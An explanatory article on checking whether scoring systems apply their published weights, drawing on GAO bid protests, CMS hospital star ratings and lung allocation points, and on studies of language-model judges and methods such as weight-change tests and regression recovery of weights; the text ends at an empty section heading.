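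GAO's *DAS Federal, LLC* (2026) is a clearer example of an unstated criterion. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US public health insurance agency, wanted a firm to run its training website. One criterion was corporate experience, meaning how closely a firm's earlier work resembled the new job. The evaluators marked DAS Federal down on this criterion because it had not included a "formal risk matrix" or matched its proposed metrics to the agency's targets. Those are parts of a plan for the new contract, but this part of the quotation was supposed to cover only past contracts, so, as GAO pointed out, the firm lost credit for following the instructions.

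The evaluators also contradicted themselves. They listed twelve strengths and no weaknesses in DAS Federal's written plan, and described five of the strengths as a benefit to the agency. But they gave the plan only the middle rating because, they said, it offered no benefits beyond the basic requirements. The firm had bid $49.2 million and lost to a rival that bid $52.3 million.

GAO's decision in *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026) depended partly on tracing a finding back to the record. The Defense Intelligence Agency had recorded bidders' oral proposals for an $815 million contract. Its evaluators made one negative finding against SOS International, saying that the firm's answer to a question about video systems relied on a military network that had been out of use for more than eight years. GAO's reviewers listened to the four-and-a-half-minute answer and heard no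 mention of the network. The firm had named it once, in reply to a different question. The winner had the same overall rating and no negative findings, but its price was about $8 million higher, so the unsupported finding may have decided who won the contract.

### How far reviewers defer to evaluators

GAO checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the solicitation. It does not rescore the bids, so a bidder who merely disagrees with a score will lose the protest. Evaluators may use unlisted considerations if the listed criteria reasonably and logically cover them. In *DarkStar Intelligence, LLC* (2026), the losing firm argued that the agency had used unstated criteria and ignored price, and GAO denied the protest.

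This leeway extends to how often a single feature counts. In the intelligence contract, the evaluators credited the winner three times for plans connected with "upskilling" the existing workforce and marked Amentum down twice for not mentioning it. Amentum called this triple and double counting. GAO accepts that repeated credit for one benefit can greatly exaggerate the importance of a criterion, and forbids it where criteria have separate weights. Here it found that the comments concerned different things, such as training, recruitment and the handover between contractors, and allowed them. (It sustained Amentum's protest for another reason: the firm had in fact talked about upskilling, and the evaluators seemed to have read its proposal more strictly than the winner's.)

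GAO defers less to an agency that changes its explanation. It will accept a later explanation that fills in details and fits the original record, but gives little weight to new judgements that officials make after a protest is filed. CMS argued that its criticism of the risk matrix had been about a lack of concrete examples. GAO didn't believe this explanation after reading what the evaluators had written at the time.

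None of these decisions measured a weight. Federal agencies need not publish numerical weights, so there were none to check the scoring against. SOS International argued that the agency had ignored the published order of importance of its three technical subfactors. GAO did not decide that question because the protest had already succeeded, but it suggested that the agency might want to consider it. A sustained protest is therefore good evidence that evaluators broke a stated rule, but the denial of a protest is only weak evidence that they applied the right weights.

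### Hospital star ratings: correct sums with the wrong weights inside

CMS also rates American hospitals from one to five stars. Until 2021 it used a method that would have passed a recalculation but gave some measures almost no influence. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), which the Yale research centre YNHHSC/CORE wrote for the agency, describes the method. CMS sorted 57 measures into seven groups. Mortality, readmission, safety of care and patient experience each had 22% of the weight, and three groups of process measures, such as timeliness, had 4% each.

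CMS set the weights within each group using a latent variable model, a statistical method that assumes one hidden trait, such as a hospital's general safety, drives all the measures in the group. The model gives each measure a loading, a number for how closely the measure follows the hidden trait. Measures that agree with each other get higher loadings, and so do measures based on more patients. CMS re-estimated the loadings for every release instead of fixing them in advance.

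In the safety group, one measure took over. PSI-90, a composite of ten kinds of complication such as falls and pressure ulcers, had a loading of 0.90 in February 2019. Complications after hip and knee replacements had 0.20, and six infection measures had between 0.01 and 0.07. In a textbook model of this type, a measure with loading λ counts towards the group score in proportion to λ ÷ (1 − λ²). For PSI-90 that is 4.74, and for the other seven measures together it is 0.42, which gives PSI-90 about 92% of the safety score. It would then have about 20% of the whole rating, nearly as much as the entire mortality group. (CMS's model also adjusted for each hospital's patient numbers, so the exact share varied.)

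Rush University Medical Center in Chicago noticed the shift in weights in 2018, when CMS told it that its rating would fall from five stars to three. According to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*, Rush had improved in many areas, but slightly different correlations in the new data had moved the emphasis from PSI-90 to hip and knee complications, which affect far fewer patients. Hospital Peer Review, a trade newsletter, dates the shift one release earlier, to December 2017. Dan Adelman of Chicago Booth, who studied the method, says that a hospital could improve on every measure and still lose stars. He compares it to a teacher who announces the weights for tests and homework at the end of term, after seeing how the students did.

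Rush told CMS that it had been miscalculating the ratings since 2016. An agency spokesperson told Hospital Peer Review that Rush's analysis was inaccurate and that no analysis had demonstrated any miscalculation. CMS may well have been right in the narrow sense, since Rush's complaint didn't depend on an arithmetical error. Rush objected to weights that nobody had chosen, not to the group weights, which were 22 and 4, as published.

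CMS postponed the release, and its contractor tried other ways of allowing for the fact that some measures are more precise than others. With the same February 2019 data, the loadings changed completely:

| Adjustment for precision | PSI-90 | Hip and knee complications | Bloodstream infections from central lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients or similar (in use) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Logarithm of that number | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
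| Width of the confidence interval | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

Few patients or hospital managers would realise that taking the logarithm of the denominator can determine whether bloodstream infections matter to a hospital's score. YNHHSC/CORE also report that one infection measure had a slightly negative loading in July 2018, so in theory a hospital could lose points by preventing infections. The practical effect was tiny, but CMS decided to drop any measure with a significantly negative loading.

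When the ratings finally came out in February 2019, PSI-90 dominated the safety group again and Rush got four stars. Rush's chief analytics officer said in Rush University's *Rush Hospitals Receive Four Stars* that such shifts had more to do with measurement than with quality of care.

In December 2020, CMS's *CY 2021 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2020) officially replaced the latent variable model with a simple average of the measures in each group, starting with the 2021 ratings, so that hospitals could better predict their scores. A simple average ignores how many patients each measure covers, which the old model had tried to account for. But a hospital that reports eight safety measures now knows that each one makes up an eighth of its safety score, and an auditor can check this with a calculator.

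### Lung allocation: the published points were wrong

The US system for allocating donor lungs had a different problem. It applied the published points as written, but they did not have the effect their designers intended.

Since 9 March 2023, each patient waiting for a lung has had a composite score out of 100, which adds up points for medical urgency, expected survival and several other criteria. Blood type is worth up to 5 points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, or OPTN (2023), which sets the rules, explains that patients with blood type O get the most because they can only receive lungs from type O donors. Type O lungs can also go to patients of other types, so type O patients face more competition for fewer organs.

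Lyden, Valapour and colleagues report in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the computer simulation the designers used to test their points contained an error. It seems to have let patients compete for lungs regardless of blood type compatibility. A simulated type O patient could then receive a type A lung, which made type O look like much less of a disadvantage than it is. The designers set the points based on that result.

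Recalculating any patient's score would have revealed no error. According to a policy notice from OPTN (2023), the reasons for the revision were the simulation error, trends that staff saw while monitoring the new policy, and concerns from the transplant community. After a special two-week consultation, the board quickly approved new points. The *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, the organisation that ran the network, lists them as 5 for type O, 2.2382 for type B, 0.3032 for type A and 0 for type AB. They took effect on 27 September, less than seven months after the score itself.

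*Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports that type O patients received 11.6% more lung-alone transplants after the change. Deaths on the waiting list stayed about the same or fell for every blood type. The median distance between donor hospital and transplant centre rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles.

Those figures cover only three months, and transplant numbers vary for other reasons. A monitoring report from OPTN (2024) gives a more informative figure. Its analysts took each recipient's score at the time of transplant and subtracted the blood type points. Type O recipients had the highest median both before and after the revision. This suggests that type O patients still needed higher scores on the other criteria than other patients did to get a lung. An auditor checking only whether staff had applied the prescribed points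 would have passed the system both before and after September.

### Public audit offices and Parcoursup

National audit offices have begun to examine algorithms too, though seldom their weights. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. It checked who was responsible for each algorithm, the quality of the model and data, privacy, and IT security. These checks are sensible, but a buyer's scoring model could have a named owner, good documentation and strict access controls and still give price twice its published weight.

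The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published the white paper *Auditing machine learning algorithms* in 2020. It covers how to audit a project's planning, data, development and daily use, and includes tests on the model's output, such as comparing its errors between groups of people. Such a comparison could reveal that newcomers do worse than incumbents with equally good bids, if someone has independently judged which bids are equally good. It would not reveal whether the model gives quality a weight of 50 or 35.

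France has addressed the problem by requiring disclosure. Since 2018, school leavers have applied to higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup. Each selective course ranks its own applicants, and many selection committees start from a spreadsheet with their own weights for school marks and other criteria. The French press calls these spreadsheets "local algorithms". Students' unions wanted to see them, and in April 2020 the Constitutional Council ruled that universities and colleges need not publish the algorithm itself, but must publish, after the admissions round, the criteria they used to examine applications and, where relevant, how far they relied on an algorithm.

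An outsider can look for criteria that a college used but didn't announce, but can't recalculate the scores, because that would take the exact weights and the applicants' sub-scores, which are personal data. A rejected applicant can ask the college about the criteria and the reasons for its decision, but can seldom tell from a single file how the committee weighted the criteria across thousands of applicants.

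### Which checks still work on a trained model

The first and last checks on the auditor's list need only small changes. The published criteria are the same whoever does the scoring. To check for late changes, the auditor needs the exact model version, full instructions, settings and date for every run. This matters more than it did with a spreadsheet, because a supplier can update a hosted model mid-tender without telling the buyer. Bid 12 might then be scored by a different model than Bid 1.

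Tracing scores to their evidence works in part. If a language model gives a reason for each sub-score, an auditor can look up the passage it cites and will catch invented evidence, as GAO's reviewers did with the recording. But finding the passage doesn't prove that it led to the score. The model may have given a 78 because the bid was long and fluent, then generated a plausible reason. Human evaluators do this too, but an auditor can interview them.

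The lack of a written record most hinders the search for unstated criteria. GAO found one at the VA because the contracting officer had described her three-year cut-off, and one at CMS because the evaluators had complained in writing about a missing risk matrix. A model that learned to favour incumbents from old awards has no such written rule, and its comments on a newcomer's bid may mention only the published criteria. If the buyer asks the model for an explanation after someone complains, GAO's reasons for distrusting late explanations apply at least as strongly.

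Whether recalculation works depends on how the buyer uses the model. With separate scoring, the auditor can redo the weighted sum as before, but the sub-scores may already be distorted, as when PSI-90's hidden dominance distorted a sub-score that was correctly weighted at 22%. With holistic scoring, there is no sum to redo. The auditor can run the model again on the same bid, and a change from 74 to 69 matters in a tender where half a point decides the winner. But getting 74 every time shows only that the model is consistent, and it could still be giving quality the wrong weight of 35 on every run.

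## Find where the weights enter, and change them

Before choosing a test, an auditor has to find where the weights are in the system. The auditor can usually do this in an afternoon by reading the code and the model's instructions.

| Design | Where the weights are | What the auditor can check directly | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | A spreadsheet or a few lines of code | The whole weighted sum | The sub-scores |
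| Separate sub-scores, combined by a model | The instructions for the last step | The wording of those instructions | The sub-scores, and whether the total depends on them |
| Holistic scoring | The instructions | The wording of the instructions | Everything else |
| Model fitted to past awards | Usually nowhere | Nothing | Everything |

The second design is easy to mistake for the first. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) describes both, used to grade how well a passage answers a search query. A language model marked each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each. In one version, ordinary code added up the marks and converted the sum to a grade (10 to 12 became a 3, 7 to 9 became a 2, and so on). In the other, a final prompt gave the model the passage again with the four marks and asked for an overall grade. Anyone can redo the first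 calculation by hand, but in the second version the grade need not follow from the marks, because the model may base it on a fresh reading of the passage. A supplier could truthfully say that either version "scores each criterion separately", so the auditor should ask to see how the marks are turned into a grade.

If a model fitted to past awards takes only the application as input, it gives a bid the same score whether the call sets the weights at 50/30/20 or 20/50/30. It can therefore apply the prescribed weights in at most one of those two tenders, and an auditor can establish this without running the model.

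### The halo effect

The best-known problem with separate sub-scores is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks on individual criteria. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920.

Suppose that in the example tender a formula scores price and a model marks quality and sustainability. If 30% of each mark reflects how well the bid is written, the weights that bidders face are:

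- quality: 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%
- price: 30%
- sustainability: 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%
- writing: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 21%

Writing now counts for more than sustainability, although the spreadsheet still shows weights of 50, 30 and 20. If the overall impression is instead the average of the quality and sustainability scores, the halo effect brings their weights closer together, to 45.5% for quality and 24.5% for sustainability.

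Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for this in twelve language models that scored 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English. A statistical model first accounted for the quality of each essay, the difficulty of each criterion and the harshness of each language model. Halo was any remaining correlation between an essay's errors on different criteria. Sub-scores from a single call showed halo. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved it, and this is cheap enough that a buyer has little reason not to do it. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models had more halo than trained human raters, so a buyer who replaces a panel with a model isn't necessarily worse off.

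Asking for separate marks may weaken a model's agreement with human raters, though. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that language models agreed with human raters better on one overall score than on separate traits. Agreement on a trait can also mislead. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language writing, models prompted for an overall score sometimes matched the human marks for a single trait better than models prompted for that trait. The human marks for different traits rose and fell together, so a general impression predicted all of them. Similarly, a model could match a panel's sustainability marks on most bids by marking each bid's overall quality. To detect this, the auditor needs bids that are strong on some criteria and weak on others.

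*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of this kind. It has 425 questions about images, each with two answers, and human annotators said which answer was better on each of several criteria. In 315 of the cases, they preferred different answers on different criteria. Xiong and colleagues then asked 25 models about one criterion at a time. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got every criterion right in 32.78% of the open-ended cases and 53.17% of the reasoning cases.

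Those figures are less bad than they sound. The open-ended cases have 3.3 criteria on average and o4-mini was right on about 70% of single judgements, so independent mistakes alone would leave roughly 30% of cases fully correct. More worryingly, in about a third of the open-ended cases with a conflict, even the most sensitive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, preferred the same answer on both criteria in every conflict the humans had recorded. That looks a lot like a halo effect, although each call asked about only one criterion.

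Training on overall verdicts can make this worse. UnifiedReward, a model fine-tuned as a judge, detected a conflict in 22% of the reasoning cases that contained one, compared with 66% for its base model. Two other judges built on the same base model declined much less, and both detected conflicts in the open-ended cases more often than the base model did. A scoring model fitted to past awards is also trained on overall verdicts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but the test design can be applied directly to tenders.

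### Faults that separate calls leave in place

Overlapping criteria give a bidder credit twice. If the descriptions of quality and of sustainability both mention an electric van fleet, the fleet earns points at a weight of 0.5 and again at 0.2. Arithmetic outside the model can't remove the double credit, so someone has to rewrite the criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns about this overlap in rubrics that give every criterion equal weight. It also describes a related fault, in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and each earns as much as the fact.

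Models also differ in how harshly they mark. Sunkavalli's twelve models correlated about equally well with the human scores, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Harshness does little harm while one model marks every bid, because a constant penalty lowers every bidder's quality mark equally. It does matter when a call sets a minimum score, or when the supplier changes the model partway through the marking. All five version changes in the study shifted the marks, one of them by 133 points. An equivalent shift in quality marks, 13 points out of 100, would move a bid's total by more than 6 points. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. Averaging repeated runs made the marks steadier but no more accurate.

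If a second model gives a plan the same sub-scores as the first, that is only weak evidence that the scores are right, so the auditor still needs some marks from people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two cheaper classifiers with human judgements on 5,003 items. On every set of graded criteria, the models agreed with one another more than with the humans. Where one of the classifiers, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. The pattern held whether the language models read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

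### Reweighting against prompting and fine-tuning

Despite those faults, there is now decent evidence that taking the weights out of the model helps. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, once overall and once on each of 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict each language model's overall choices from its attribute judgements.

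The judges mostly agreed on the attributes but weighted them differently. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, on average across 19 judges (excluding two with severe position bias). Each judge's fitted weights were stable from one half of the data to the other, but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. Changing the model in a holistic scorer can therefore change the weights even if the instructions stay the same.

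The judges agreed much less on some of the most important attributes. When they picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time. "Quality" in a tender is closer to attributes like factual accuracy than to the easy ones.

Next, Cao and colleagues tried to make the judges match reference verdicts, which came from people, other AI systems or benchmarks. Reweighting kept the attribute judgements fixed and learned new weights for them. It raised average agreement from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. On four judges they also tried a rubric prompt and fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself:

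| Judge | Unadapted | Rubric prompt, six attributes | Reweighting, same six | Reweighting, all 87 | Fine-tuning, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels from each data source, but fine-tuning won on three of them with all the labels. A buyer who has thousands of old decisions and wants only to predict what a panel would have decided might reasonably choose fine-tuning. But a buyer who must apply prescribed weights doesn't need to learn them from labels, because they are already stated in the call.

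The rubric prompt raised the smallest judge's (Qwen3.5-4B's) agreement with the reference verdicts by 3 points, while its weights moved further from the target weights (their similarity fell from 59% to 54%). The other three judges' weights moved closer. So a scorer can agree with the panel more often while following the panel's weights less, and an auditor can't rule this out from a supplier's accuracy figures.

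The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because the rubrics listed six attributes and left the judge to decide their relative importance. A prompt that includes a weight, such as "quality counts for 50%", gives the model more information.

### The weight-change test

The cheapest test of a holistic scorer is to change the weights in its instructions, leave the bid alone, and see whether the score moves as far as the arithmetic requires. Take a bid with sub-scores of 80 on quality, 40 on price and 60 on sustainability:

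- under 50/30/20 it should score 40 + 12 + 12 = 64
- under 20/50/30 it should score 16 + 20 + 18 = 54

The required change is −10. If the model's score drops from 71 to 68, it has made 30% of the required change. In general, with old weights wᵢ, new weights wᵢ′ and sub-scores xᵢ,

response = (new score − old score) ÷ Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)xᵢ

A response of 100% means the score changes by the amount the instructions require. At 0% the stated weights have no effect, and below 0% the score moves in the wrong direction.

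The model in the example started at 71 instead of 64, but this didn't affect the result. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so a model that scores every criterion too high by the same amount adds that amount to both totals, and it cancels out in the difference between them. For the same reason, the test needs bids whose scores vary across the criteria. A bid with 70 on every criterion should score 70 under any weights. It makes a good control, because any change in its score must come from random variation or from the effect of the new wording on the model.

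Random variation can easily hide the result. If repeated scores for one bid have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that applies the weights exactly could show a response from about 45% to 155% when tested once under each set of weights. With 16 runs under each set, the range narrows to roughly 86% to 114%. A bid whose required change is only 2 points isn't worth testing.

A holistic scorer returns no sub-scores, so the tester has to get them elsewhere, preferably from a panel. Asking the same model for each sub-score in a separate call is cheaper, but then the test shows only whether the model's total fits its own marks. Errors in the sub-scores distort the result whichever source is used. If the plan above really deserved 70 on quality, the required change would be −7, and a model that made exactly this change would appear to have a response of 70%. Using thirty bids with different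 profiles keeps one bad mark from determining the result. Swapping two weights at a time also helps, since a model may respond to changes between quality and price but ignore changes in the weight on sustainability.

### Uyar's families of rubrics

The weight-change test also works on a model that picks the better of two bids, except that you check whether the winner changes instead of the score. Uyar did this systematically in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, using groups of prompts called criterion families. Each family has two candidates and four versions of the criterion: a base version, two paraphrases with the same meaning, and a reversed version under which the other candidate should win. A model passes only if it picks the right candidate under all four versions.

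In the task closest to scored tenders, the candidates are two short, true biographies of the same person. Both include the same occupation, but each has a different second fact, such as the person's field, and a rubric gives one of these second facts more weight. In one family, the biographies of the author Loretta Graziano Breuning differed in whether they listed her field as happiness or management. The base rubric favoured happiness and the reversed one management. Only the weights differ between the rubrics, so knowledge about Breuning can't settle which biography should win.

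Uyar tested two small open models on 600 such families, with a standard prompt and with a strict one that told the model more forcefully to follow the criterion:

| Model and prompt | Base version right | Whole family right | Reversal right, if base was right | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.740 | 0.292 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, strict | 0.863 | 0.670 | 0.849 | 0.203 |
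| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.429 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict | 0.577 | 0.132 | 0.399 | 0.998 |

Llama got almost three-quarters of the base versions right, but it got every version in a family right only about a fifth of the time, compared with one in sixteen for random guessing. An auditor who tested only the base versions would therefore overestimate its accuracy. Both models did better on paraphrases than on reversals. Llama's main fault was reacting too little when the weights changed. Of the families where it got the base version right, it also got both paraphrases right in 78% but the reversal right in only 43%.

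In a second task, the criterion was an answer key, and only one of the two candidates matched it. Both models got every base version and at least 97% of whole families right. Following a criterion is evidently much easier when one candidate plainly meets it and the other doesn't, but competing bids seldom differ so clearly.

### Order effects

The last column of the table does much to explain the failures. Uyar showed the model each pair of biographies in both orders and, for each biography, added the log probabilities the model gave to choosing it. A fixed preference for whichever biography comes first helps each one once, so it largely cancels out, and the combined verdict then depends on the rubric's small remaining influence. With the strict prompt, Llama chose the first biography 99.4% of the time, so a buyer who ran each comparison only once would in effect be awarding contracts by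 file order.

Uyar read 50 failures for each model under the standard prompt and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to order effects. Only 15 of Qwen's and 3 of Llama's were plain failures to follow the criterion, but these counts are probably too low because the labelling rule gave order effects priority. In the 184 families where order made no difference for Qwen, the share it got entirely right was still 22 percentage points below the share whose base version it got right.

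The strict prompt closed nearly all of the small gap on the answer-key task. On the biographies, it helped Qwen but made Llama worse. Telling a model to follow the criterion adds emphasis but doesn't give it a better way to compare two similar candidates. In Uyar's view, the strict prompt seems to have strengthened the wrong comparison in Llama, the one between positions.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also found order effects in hiring. All four language models chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second, and two of them picked the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. Anyone who uses a model to compare bids in pairs should run both orders and treat the comparison as inconclusive if the model picks a different bid each time.

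### Weight changes on 2026 models

Uyar's two models date from 2024 and are far weaker than what a buyer can get now. So is the one in Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, who reversed the meaning of a criterion and found that Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. (Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty.)

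The best evidence on recent models comes from medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 1,248 patient descriptions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three levels of reasoning. They told the models how bad a missed emergency is relative to a needless hospital referral, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. That ratio is a weight, and it implies a cut-off for referral. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (1 + r), which is 1 in 11 when r is 10.

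Each model was also asked, in separate calls, how likely an emergency was. Comparing these probabilities with the model's decisions showed the cut-off it had used, and therefore the ratio it had applied. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, always adjusted their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted theirs with reasoning off, but the DeepSeek models followed the ratios closely with reasoning on. An auditor should therefore record the reasoning setting along with the model version.

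When the prompt stated no ratio, the implied ratio varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. If a buyer's instructions leave out the weights, the weights applied depend on which software the buyer chooses.

This is a clear improvement on earlier models. Some of the same researchers had run a similar test on GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far each model moved from its default weights towards the stated ones, and counted a move of 80% to 120% of that distance as on target. GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, yet it still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

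Triage is simpler than a tender because it involves one ratio and a yes-or-no decision. A model that follows "ten times worse" may still handle three weights and a score out of 100 badly. The results suggest that a buyer can't tell from a model's reputation whether it will apply the weights, and changing the weights and rescoring its own bids to check would cost the buyer very little.

### A full response with the wrong weights

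A model can respond perfectly to changed weights and still apply the wrong ones. Suppose it always sets the weight for quality 10 points too high and the weight for price 10 points too low. Given weights of 50/30/20, it uses 60/20/20. Given 20/50/30, it uses 30/40/30. A bid with sub-scores of 80, 40 and 60 then scores 68 under the first set and 58 under the second. That change of −10 is exactly what the new weights require, and the response is 100% on every other bid too. But under the published weights Bid B should beat Bid A by 72.5 to 72, and this model gives the contract to Bid A by 74 to 69.

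The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that doesn't respond to its instructions can still score this year's tender correctly if its default weights happen to match 50/30/20. A response near zero shows that the instructions don't control the weights, which is reason enough to distrust the model in the next tender, when the weights may be different. The auditor has to estimate the weights to learn which ones the model used in this tender.

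## Recover the weights from past scores

An auditor can estimate the weights a model actually applied from the scores it has already given. The usual method is regression, which finds the weighted sum that comes closest to those scores. It requires only the files, so an audit office can use it even if the supplier refuses access to the model.

### Fit a weighted sum to the scores

For every past bid, the auditor collects the model's final score and a sub-score on each criterion. For the example tender the equation is

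S = b₀ + b₁ × quality + b₂ × price + b₃ × sustainability + e

S is the model's score, b₀ is a constant, and e is the error, the part of the score that the weighted sum does not account for. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the recovered weights. Software finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose the regression returns a constant of 3 and coefficients of 0.38 for quality, 0.41 for price and 0.19 for the third criterion. Two bids that differ only by one point on quality will then differ by 0.38 points in total, on average, although the call specified 0.5, and price now counts more than quality. The constant absorbs the model's overall harshness, which varied widely among Sunkavalli's essay-scoring models.

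The software also reports R², a measure of fit:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the scores from their mean)

An R² of 1 means that the weighted sum reproduces every score, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than giving every bid the average score. A high R² shows that the scores follow some weighted sum, but the weights may be unlawful. For example, a model that applied 0.38, 0.41 and 0.19 exactly would have an R² of 1. A low R² means that the scores vary at random, that the model combines the criteria in some other way, or that it uses something outside them.

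As in the weight-change test, the sub-scores should come from people who haven't seen the model's marks. Random errors in their marks for a criterion make its estimated weight too low. If a fifth of the variation in a panel's quality marks is noise, a model that gives true quality a weight of 0.5 will appear to give it 0.4. Price has no marking error, so its estimate stays at 0.3, and a model that applies the prescribed weights appears to favour cheap bids. Averaging the marks of two assessors raises the estimate for quality to 0.44.

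### How many bids it takes

A recovered weight comes with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one set of bids to another. For quality it is roughly

standard error = (standard deviation of e) ÷ (standard deviation of quality × √n) × √VIF

where n is the number of bids. VIF is the variance inflation factor, 1 ÷ (1 − R²ᵩ), and R²ᵩ is the R² from a regression of quality on the other criteria. If quality is unrelated to them, VIF is 1.

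Suppose the auditor has 50 bids, the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the quality marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the estimated weight is then 0.057, so the 95% interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the estimate. That is too wide to distinguish a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.4. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 250 bids.

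Collinearity, meaning that criteria move together, quickly raises the number of bids needed. If quality and sustainability correlate at 0.9, VIF is 5.3 and the auditor needs about 1,300 bids. If they are always equal, as in the old tenders described earlier, no number of bids is enough to separate their weights. The auditor can still estimate their combined weight, and so may be able to show that quality and sustainability together get 70 without knowing how the model splits it.

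Few tenders attract 50 bids, so the auditor will usually have to pool bids from several tenders that had the same published weights and model version.

### Recovering weights from choices between pairs

Some models only pick the better of two bids. Logistic regression handles this by predicting the probability that the first bid wins:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)))

Here d₁ is the first bid's quality sub-score minus the second's, and d₂ and d₃ are the same differences for price and sustainability. The constant b₀ measures any preference for whichever bid comes first.

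The weights depend only on the ratios between the coefficients. Coefficients of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 give weights of 50, 30 and 20, and so do coefficients of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which describe a model that makes fewer random choices. If the choices contain no randomness and a weighted sum explains every one, the estimates never converge, because larger coefficients always fit slightly better. The auditor then has to report the whole range of weights that reproduces the choices.

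Cao and colleagues fitted their 21 judges this way. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Some were odd, such as Gemma-3-27B giving more weight to empathy than to correctness. They note that such weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation.

### Policy capturing

Psychologists developed this method to study people. In a policy-capturing study, a judge rates many cases whose features vary, and a regression recovers the weight the judge gave each feature. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) traces the approach to Hammond's work in the 1950s. Researchers often compare the recovered weights with the weights judges say they use, and find that people have some but limited insight into their own weights. A mismatch can mean that the judge lacks insight or is inconsistent, or that the researcher measured the wrong features. An auditor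 also risks measuring the wrong features.

The tradition also has a formula for how well a judge's ratings track the truth, the lens model equation. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies it to language models:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the features predicts the truth.
- Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judgements.
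- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

For a scored tender, the "truth" is the total under the prescribed weights. That total is exactly a weighted sum, so Rₑ is 1, the second term is zero, and rₐ = G × Rₛ. A model's scores differ from the prescribed totals either because its recovered weights are wrong (G is low) or because something else affects its scores (Rₛ is low).

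One task in *Represented but misread* was to spot deceptive reviews. After the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no relation to the truth (a correlation of 0.03). They did not use the most useful single cue, the number of first-person pronouns. The analysis could detect the reliance on length because length was one of the features it measured.

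### Grant reviewers at the NIH

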